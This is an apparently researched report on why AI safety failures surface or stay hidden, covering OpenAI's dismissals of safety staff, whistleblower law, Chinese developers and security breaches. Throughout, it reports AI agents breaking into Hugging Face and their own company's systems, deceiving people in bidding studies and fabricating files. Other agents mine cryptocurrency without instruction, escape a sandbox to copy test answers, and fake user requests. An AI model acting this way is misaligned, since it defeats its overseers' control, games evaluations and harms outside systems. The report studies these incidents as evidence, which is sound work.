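Eleven of the thirteen signatories had worked at OpenAI. VentureBeat describes the other two as a Google DeepMind researcher who had earlier worked at Anthropic, and a former DeepMind researcher. OpenAI accounts for 85 percent of the signatories, compared with 48 percent of the 21 cases. But organisers recruit people they know, and Kokotajlo was one of the organisers, so the list is weak evidence of how worried staff at Meta or xAI were.

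Critics noticed how few specific failures the signatories described. Platformer's article notes that Kokotajlo made only one concrete allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* story, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed that Bing had run a small trial of an early version of the model. Platformer also suggests that confidentiality agreements stopped the signatories from saying more. If that is right, the letter shows only that some insiders were worried, not what OpenAI had done.

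The third event came in July, when the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to SEC whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations of securities law. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such reports and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The public learned of the complaint only because a copy reached the newspaper.

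That year OpenAI also set up a hotline for anonymous concerns, and in October it published its policy on how staff can raise concerns.

These reforms make OpenAI harder to compare with other companies. Once it had released its former staff from their agreements, they could talk about the company with less risk. In July 2024 insiders revealed both the 2023 intrusion, which OpenAI had not announced, and the rushed tests of GPT-4o. The timing does not prove that the release caused either disclosure, and some of the people who talked may still have worked there. But if other companies kept similar agreements that nobody reported, OpenAI would have looked worse than those companies partly because it had dropped a bad practice.

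### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and programme manager Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

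OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), it told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several policy violations. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On October 9 it added that an internal investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. In the same statement, quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), it denied ever having dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

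The three gave their side on October 8 in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also deny leaking material for an article in The Information about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
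- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of bad behaviour. He says he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details before he shared anything. The reason he was given, he says, was that he talked too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT department had not removed it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, and told the executive within minutes.

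Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni shared information outside the company, but they disagree about whether the rules allowed it. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". That makes an honest misunderstanding plausible, but it also means they may have broken a rule without knowing. OpenAI has evidence that could settle the matter but has not published it, perhaps for legal reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were retaliation. If they were, and the table of exposures included them, OpenAI would account for 11 of 22 cases.

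Earlier departures make critics suspicious. OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in spring 2024 for alleged leaks, and Silicon UK reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. His account closely resembles Balesni's. He had earlier annoyed managers by sending board members a memo on the company's weak security. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

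This pattern also has an innocent explanation. Safety researchers handle secrets and regularly talk to outsiders, so they are more likely than most staff to break rules on sharing information, even if nobody wants to punish them. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treats people who share similar material for reasons unrelated to safety.

There is little direct evidence about how the dismissals affected other employees. The three dismissed researchers say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They probably still talk to some of those colleagues, but they are also arguing for a cause. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, repeats their fear of a chilling effect but cites no other witness. No survey compares OpenAI staff before and after October. A fall in insider exposures would be hard to detect, because the table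 contains none from OpenAI since July 2024. Before the dismissals, Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks (Fortune, 2024).

Any effect may appear in outside evaluators' reports before it appears in the press. Korbak's job was to tell one such evaluator, METR, what it needed to know. Staff who are unsure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less, which would make its reports less complete in a way readers would not notice. The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors a permanent place inside the company. OpenAI answered that it was finalising contracts with assessors and would announce details within weeks.

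Staff at other companies have spoken out too. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. This was a far bigger story than most of the 21 cases. But a warning about AI in general does not expose a particular shortfall, so it would not add to Anthropic's total. Companies can therefore rank quite differently on public criticism than on exposed failures.

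### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues object that this threshold is too high. However, the threshold does not apply when employees report that a developer has broken the act itself, which the act also protects. Because the act requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, a tester who saw colleagues skip a test that the framework required could report it without showing that anyone was in danger.

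SB 53's protection depends on who receives the report, and its list of recipients includes neither other AI companies nor outside evaluators such as METR. Even if Korbak's and Balesni's accounts are accurate, the act would not clearly protect the conversations they say they lost their jobs over. Concerns they raised with their own managers might qualify. They make no legal claim in their letter.

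California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law to a government body. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most other states also protect only reports of legal violations, with New York the exception. Laws with this limit don't protect employees who report dangerous but legal uses of AI.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive, which is broader than SB 53, has also protected employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of the AI Act. Unlike SB 53, it protects some people who go to the press, for instance when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. The protection is designed for people who work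 in the EU, so although a researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a tip, European law would probably give them little help if an American employer retaliated.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had taken up the OpenAI whistleblowers' complaint in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration, where the public cannot follow them.

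The bill had not passed by August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote and add that the amendment also covers contractors. Congress has otherwise moved slowly on AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor.

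Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Hugging Face attack. They argue that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might break out of its test environment and warned a government body. Under SB 53, protection would depend on whether the employee worked on safety and could reasonably have expected catastrophic damage, or could point to a breach of the act. The attack fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

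### What the companies promise their staff

Companies can promise their staff more than the law requires. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, examined seven of them in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. The policy sets out where staff can take concerns, offers an anonymous hotline and forbids retaliation. It also confirms their right to contact government agencies.

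Anthropic put its main promises into its safety framework in October 2024, three months after its severance terms became public. It committed to providing an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and to protecting people who used it. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns or revealing that a clause existed. A ban on revealing such clauses had helped keep OpenAI's agreements secret.

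Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation and tell staff how to report misconduct. These codes cover matters such as bribery and harassment, and give little guidance to a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but cannot name a rule that someone has broken. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI briefly promises to protect staff who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

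The differences narrowed when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Large developers must now let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter. Written policies still leave important questions open. OpenAI had the fullest published policy in 2025, yet a year later Korbak and colleagues had to ask it to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

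Internal channels also make the public record harder to interpret. Few insiders will go to newspapers if a company listens to its staff and fixes what they report, or if its staff are too frightened to talk. Insiders have exposed one case each at Anthropic and Meta and none at Google or xAI, and the companies' published policies do not show which reason applies.

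## Why is so little known about safety failures at Chinese developers?

Only one of the 21 exposures listed above involves a Chinese developer, DeepSeek, which left a database of users' chats open to the internet. Yet *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, and the best of them are only months behind their American competitors. Either Chinese companies fail less often than Western ones, or the public hears about fewer of their failures.

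### What researchers have published

The broadest look at the subject so far is a September Reuters review, *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Reuters examined more than 200 documents, from university papers to technical reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits on what they could do. It found no evidence that such an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded a shutdown.

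In a typical study, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and two other institutions had agents bid against each other for simulated contracts in March 2026. Each agent had information on what its product could do and what the customer required. Agents running on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions, compared with 84 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models in the same test produced similar results.

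Researchers from Shanghai AI Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology gave 11 agents tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. Some agents guessed answers or fabricated files instead of reporting failure, and this happened with both Chinese and American models. *跟美國模型一起學壞？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese article on the Reuters review, explains that the researchers distinguished this from ordinary AI errors because the agents had enough information to determine that they had failed.

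The review also covers an unstaged incident. In March 2026, an agent called ROME, developed by researchers linked to Alibaba, connected from Alibaba's cloud to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, without being told to do either. Alibaba's security systems detected the activity and stopped it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from published research, not leaks. Most cases come from controlled experiments, many of which researchers designed to provoke failures, so they do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. People outside China built some of the agents on Chinese models, so studies of those agents can provide some evidence about the models but very little about the companies that trained them.

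The research shows that Chinese institutions can publish unflattering results about Chinese models, but information from inside the companies is missing. Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, told Reuters that nobody knows whether China has had anything like the Hugging Face attack. "Incidents might not be publicly reported," he said.

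### Are Chinese models too weak to cause the same incidents?

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, suggested in September 2026 that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they ran into the problems that American companies were reporting. In July, officials at China's main internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), had estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models, was about three to six months behind the leading American ones, according to a foreign diplomat who spoke to Reuters anonymously.

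Tests by two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, support the claim that Chinese models are weaker at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any program on the target, while the best American models achieved it in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

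The two institutes also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

Hacking ability matters here because OpenAI's models could not have broken into Hugging Face without it. But the institutes call their results preliminary, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall ability from ExploitBench alone. They also tested a model that Moonshot was about to release to everyone, so the results don't cover any stronger model that a Chinese company may have been using internally.

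Even a large gap in hacking ability would account for only a few of the missing cases. Of the 20 Western cases in the table, three (one at OpenAI and two at Anthropic) involve a model gaining access to systems it should not have reached. The other 17 include missing safety documents, restrictive exit agreements, unsafe chatbots and poor security, none of which requires an exceptionally capable model.

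### What makes failures in China harder to expose

Safety failures at Chinese developers may also be less likely to become public because journalists in China have less freedom to report them. Reporters Without Borders ranked China 178th of 180 countries for press freedom in 2025. Some foreign newspapers also have fewer reporters there, because in 2020 China expelled American journalists who worked for the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*.

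Employees who want to speak out face legal risks. China's state secrets law covers science and technology, and a 2024 revision added "work secrets", information that is not classified but could do harm if it leaked. An engineer may struggle to judge whether describing a security failure would break these rules, especially at a company that works for the government. Chinese employment law also lets companies bar senior and technical staff from joining a competitor for up to two years after they leave. California does not enforce such agreements, so a researcher who leaves OpenAI after a dispute can join Anthropic immediately.

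Staff at Chinese companies probably have fewer contacts abroad, too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company was holding their passports. Such limits make it harder for staff to get to know the foreign researchers and reporters an American insider might turn to.

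Chinese regulators probably know much more than the public does. Since November 2025, most companies that run computer networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within four hours. California's SB 53 allows far more time, but under both systems the reports go to officials. A Chinese company can also be penalized for telling outsiders first. In 2021 an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used software tool, and alerted its maintainers abroad. According to Chinese press reports, the industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry.

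Some information is public but seldom reaches Western readers. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that China has made more progress on self-improving AI systems than many people in the West realise. One reason is that Chinese researchers describe the work in different terms, so a reporter who searched for the usual English phrase, or its literal translation, could miss it.

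These conditions probably keep many failures hidden, but nobody has measured how many. Most of the rules also predate the current concern about AI agents, and it is unclear how often they have stopped anyone from disclosing a safety problem.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Giving Chinese and American models the same test removes most of the difference in how visible their failures are. In the bidding and broken-tools experiments, models from both countries misbehaved in similar ways. This is evidence against the idea that Chinese companies have fewer incidents because their models behave better, but it does not show how carefully the companies contain those models.

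Chinese secrecy rules would not stop an American or German company from announcing that an escaped Chinese agent had hacked it. Reuters found no such case. This is only modest evidence that few such break-ins have happened, at least outside China, because victims may not notice an intrusion or may be unable to trace it, as the American break-ins showed.

Timing will also help show whether weaker models or secrecy better explains the lack of reported incidents. If the CAC officials were right about the gap, Chinese models should match July's best American models between about October 2026 and January 2027. If weaker models are the main reason, some incidents should start to appear after that. Continued silence would point towards secrecy, although better containment could also explain it. Moonshot has complicated this test by reducing the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi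 K3, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026).

The most direct evidence would come from the companies' own records. Anthropic found its break-ins only by reviewing its old test runs. No Chinese developer is known to have published a similar review, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies looked and found nothing, found problems and kept quiet, or never looked.

For now, Chinese companies' weaker models are a good explanation for the absence of break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. But they don't explain well why there are no reports of ordinary failures, such as rushed tests or ignored warnings, which probably happen there as they do elsewhere.

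### The dispute over Kimi K3

In August 2026, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to make international headlines for escaping a test environment. Frontier Security, a US company, ran the test using Inspect, free AI testing software that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes for anyone to use. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by The Straits Times, described the environment as the British government's, although the government had not run the test.

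The fullest account is *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 (*National Business Daily*). Frontier gave Kimi K3 hacking problems to solve inside a sandbox that was supposed to keep it off the internet. The model probed the network and found that it could not reach most websites. It could reach GitHub, a code-sharing site, because the sandbox allowed connections to a few sites for software maintenance. GitHub hosted the test's official files, including the answers. Kimi K3 downloaded the files with an ordinary command and read the answers.

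Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, blamed both the sandbox and the model, saying that Kimi K3's use of the gap suggested it lacked the internal guardrails of other models. The AI Security Institute called Frontier's claims inaccurate and irresponsible, and said the company had used Inspect wrongly, since users have to configure the environment for their own needs. Frontier replied that it had used the default settings. But according to Forkast, Inspect runs a model's commands with no sandbox by default, and the optional sandbox comes with settings that restrict internet access. Which settings Frontier used remains in dispute.

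Frontier and the institute could both be partly right. Someone left the connection open, and the model used it to cheat. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, found the result unsurprising, because a model with a goal and no clear limits may look for its own route to the answer. Wang Tiezhen, who used to work for Hugging Face in Asia, pointed out that Kimi K3 had only fetched information through an existing connection and had not attacked anyone.

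Singer also told Bloomberg that the lack of guardrails made Kimi K3 "a very good hacking model". The test does not support that, because downloading an answer sheet takes little hacking skill. The two governments had also just found Kimi K3 far behind American models, but they found that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to develop attacks. Singer's complaint about weak guardrails is therefore better founded than his claim about the model's skill.

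Moonshot declined to comment to National Business Daily, but it had touched on the subject in a technical report on July 27, eleven days before Frontier's announcement. There it warned that more capable agents explore their surroundings more aggressively and may try to cheat. It also disclosed that in early experiments, unexpected actions by its agents had repeatedly crashed the operating system beneath their sandboxes. Moonshot then moved its agents into virtual machines, which isolate them more strongly.

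That disclosure reveals more about Moonshot's practices than Frontier's test does, but the test got the press coverage. The OECD's incident monitor also has an entry on it, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), which relies on Frontier's account and places the tests in Britain. The case, like the British institute's own tests, does not belong in the table of exposures because an outside tester set up the environment.

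### What open weights reveal

Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights before Frontier announced its result, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test in a properly closed sandbox. No outsider can do that with the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face attack. In this respect, Chinese developers that publish their weights are easier to check than their American competitors.

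Nobody can learn from a model's weights what happened while the company was making it, such as Moonshot's agents crashing the company's systems. Nor can anyone learn from them whether a company tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, who can get into the company's computers, or how it treats an employee who objects to a launch. DeepSeek's exposed database also had nothing to do with its models' weights.

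*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores companies on how much they disclose about their models and how they make them. DeepSeek scored 32 out of 100 and Alibaba 26, although both publish their models' weights. The average for the 13 companies scored was 41.

Outsiders may also lose some of the access they have. Thorbecke reports that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, and that Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released the weights of its GLM 5.3 model in stages after security reviews. Both steps may be sensible precautions against misuse, but they also delay or prevent the kind of independent testing that produced most of the evidence in the Reuters review.

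### Insiders and other exceptions

At least one Chinese insider has made detailed public accusations against an AI developer. In July 2025, an anonymous author posted a long account of work on Pangu, Huawei's family of AI models, to GitHub under the title *盘古之殇*, roughly "The Sorrow of Pangu" (hw-whistleblower, 2025). The author claims to belong to the Pangu team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab. To support this, the author begins with details that an outsider would be unlikely to know, including the names of laboratory heads, the military-style names of Huawei's teams and the working Saturdays at a research site in Suzhou.

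The main accusation, according to dworks in *Huawei Accused of Cloning and Renaming Qwen and DeepSeek Models*, was that another team at Huawei had renamed Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek's models and presented them as its own. An outside group calling itself HonestAGI had already raised a similar suspicion after comparing the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei had published on June 30, with those of a Qwen model. The group found strong similarities, The Decoder reports, especially in the parameters that determine which parts of a text the model attends to. Weights can therefore hold some clues about how a company made a model, even if they reveal nothing about the company's security or treatment of staff.

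Huawei denied the plagiarism accusation. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* quotes Huawei's laboratory as saying that the model used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and outsiders have not established who was right.

Copying a competitor's model is not mainly a safety failure, so the case does not belong in the table. But it shows that the insider route exists in China, at least for someone who stays anonymous and uses a foreign website. The Chinese trade publication *EE Times China* covered the story within days, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese-language news for foreign readers.

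One exception, at Z.ai, does concern safety. Stan (2026) reports in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* that Z.ai's coding tool sent users' code to servers overseas without their consent, and that the company disabled the features responsible. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai reviewed its security and said it welcomed scrutiny in response to an incident, probably this one. The remark about scrutiny suggests that someone outside the company found the problem, but neither article identifies them.

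In September 2026, DeepSeek reported that agents in its training system had tried to fake requests from users. Like Moonshot's crashes, this was model behavior inside the company that outsiders could hardly have discovered. Chinese developers do publish some awkward findings, but these tend to be technical problems with models. Nothing comparable has come out about managers' decisions, such as rushing a test or overruling a safety team.

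### How the AI Safety Index treats missing information

The lack of information also affects how experts grade Chinese companies. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence available by June 3. Z.ai and Alibaba's cloud business each received a D- overall, and DeepSeek an F. Companies outside China also did badly, with xAI failing and the French company Mistral coming last.

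None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, which was normal in China at the time. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had published independent evaluations of extreme risks with a model until Tencent released an 81-page system card in the autumn of 2026. DeepSeek has also commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Thorbecke's column cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent came with a safety report from the developer. The figure appears in a discussion of Chinese companies, but the column does not specify whose releases the analysis covered.

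A missing safety report isn't newsworthy where developers don't usually publish one. TechCrunch could write about Google's missing model card because Google had promised model cards and usually published them. A reporter would struggle to interest an editor in the same story about DeepSeek.

The index shows how much grades depend on what outsiders can see:

| Area | Main evidence | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Meta | xAI |
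|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | Benchmark results, reported incidents | C- | C- | D- | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | Tests that companies describe | F | F | F | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | Companies' documents | D- | D- | F | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | Policies, reported conduct | F | D- | F | D+ | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, where the reviewers could use benchmark results that did not depend on the companies' cooperation. All three Chinese developers failed on risk assessment, where the reviewers relied on what companies disclosed about their own testing.

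The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. To reduce the problem, it sent every company a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. It also gave reviewers a guide to Chinese rules, which require security assessments before a company offers an AI service to the public. According to the guide, Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they expect the state to set the rules, but no binding national rule explicitly covers the extreme risks that Western frameworks address. A company could therefore comply with every Chinese rule without testing for those risks.

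In practice, the index often treats a lack of information about a practice as evidence that the company doesn't follow it. For the lower-ranked companies, its governance grades "turned largely on absence of evidence". Z.ai received an F for governance, although there was no reported case of it retaliating against a whistleblower. Alibaba received the higher grade of D-, although the reviewers had a documented case of retaliation against an employee who had reported a sexual assault.

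The overall score is the average of six areas, on a scale where a D+ is worth 1.3 points and an F close to zero. If Z.ai's unseen work on risk assessment and governance deserved the D+ that Meta received in each, its overall score would rise by up to 0.4, from 0.88 to about 1.3, roughly level with Meta's 1.32. If Z.ai does no such work, its present score is about right.

Publishing a safety framework is good practice because it lets others check the company, so a low grade for having none is fair. But an F in risk assessment doesn't show that DeepSeek does no testing. Secrecy can also improve a company's grade. The reviewers marked xAI and Meta down for well-known harms to children, but they would not have marked down a Chinese company for similar failures that nobody had reported.

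### How Chinese state media read American disclosures

Xinhua, China's state news agency, has treated the wave of incidents as an American problem. Its article *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"*, published on August 9, 2026, offered technical errors and possible commercial hype as explanations for the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It quoted Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London, who said that a warning about an unreleased model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it". The article did not mention Kimi K3, although Frontier's claims had appeared two days earlier.

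The suspicion of hype is partly reasonable, since AI companies compete to look capable, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had himself accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over its Mythos model. But hype does not explain why OpenAI was slow to disclose its agents' intrusions, because a company that wanted publicity would have disclosed them sooner.

By September, Xinhua had published an opinion piece, *Why U.S. AI giants need to hit the brakes first* (2026), which cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini had hacked into other companies during a test. The piece argued that American companies should slow down before anyone asks the rest of the world to. That argument gives Chinese developers another reason to keep quiet about their own safety failures, since a similar admission from Alibaba or Moonshot would undercut it. It is not known whether this has influenced any company's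 decision.

Chinese officials have sounded more worried. On September 1 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the CAC, said that recent escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks", without specifying whose models she meant. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published the same month, also covers loss of control. Not all Chinese media follow Xinhua's line, either. *National Business Daily*, for example, published a detailed report on Kimi K3.

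Like Xinhua, the table of exposures leaves out Chinese cases. Besides DeepSeek's database, it could include at least three more: ROME's cryptocurrency mining, Z.ai's transfer of users' code and Z.ai's missing safety framework. The last would count as a broken promise, because Z.ai was one of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul pledge. Adding these cases would raise the Chinese share from one in 21 (5 percent) to four in 24 (17 percent). The table also leaves out some Western cases, including the break-ins by Meta's and Google's models and the missing framework at Mistral, which made the same pledge. Adding those three as well would make the Chinese share four in 27 (15 percent). All of these cases were already public, so part of the apparent gap between China and the West comes from where people looked.

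## Why do security failures surface so rarely?

Security failures are rare in the public record, even at Western companies. They account for four of the 21 exposures listed above, and no one stole a model in any of those four.

A frontier developer has to protect its model weights, its research secrets (such as how it designs and trains its models) and the internal systems where staff write code and talk to each other. The threats include criminals, foreign spies and some of its own employees. Weights matter most for safety, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't get them back. They are also easy to carry, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

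### Why even the victims miss them

When a company skips a safety test, the testers and the colleagues waiting for the results know. Far fewer people can tell whether the model weights are secure, because companies deliberately limit who knows how their defences work. Outsiders can't spot weak internal security the way they can spot a missing system card.

Data theft is hard to notice because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. An organisation can miss an intrusion completely, as the victims of Claude's break-ins showed. OpenAI nearly missed one by its own agents, and discovered it only because they caused an outage, which a competent spy would take care to avoid. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the agents compromised an internal store of software packages, and the company found out in early July when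 they overloaded it.

The best-known leaks of restricted weights became public because somebody posted the weights online. This happened to Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 and to a model from Mistral in January 2024. Both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so nobody had to break in. A government that stole weights for its own use would have no reason to post them.

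The law seldom requires a company to announce the theft of its model plans or weights. Every US state has a breach-notification law, but these mostly cover personal data, such as names stored with Social Security numbers. A hacker who took the plans for a new model but no customer records would not normally trigger them. California's SB 53 requires developers to report stolen model weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury.

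### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and took details of how the company designs its technology. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told the board, and told the whole staff at a meeting in April. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also did not tell the police or the FBI.

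The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. OpenAI then told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the flaw, that the hacker was a private individual with no government ties, and that the intrusion had not affected its source code. Outsiders can't check any of this, including how the company worked out who the hacker was without going to the police.

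The leak therefore revealed more about how executives handled bad news than about the company's defences. Readers did not learn how the hacker got in or how long the access lasted. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the memo to board members that annoyed his managers, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was criticising the company's routine practice, which outsiders lack information about, but the memo is not public and OpenAI disputed his account of its security.

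This incident was more widely known inside the company than most because executives announced it to all staff, yet more than a year passed before a newspaper reported it. A weakness that only a handful of security engineers know about may never be reported.

### What prosecutors bring out

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software Google uses for large AI models. While still working there, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large models. A jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

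In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, set aside Ding's espionage convictions and acquitted him on those counts because the evidence did not establish that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The seven theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison minus one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

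The original indictment, from March 2024, described in unusual detail how Ding got round Google's controls. It alleged that he pasted material from company files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. A colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. Google's network records contained the uploads, but its investigators found most of them only after learning that he had presented his start-up to investors in Beijing.

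This is some of the best public evidence of weak internal controls at any frontier developer. It exists because Google caught Ding and prosecutors had to explain how he did it. They did not have to prove that Google was careless, and the court did not decide whether it was. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that Chhabria's ruling does not exonerate Google's security. The trial also left open whether other employees used the same trick.

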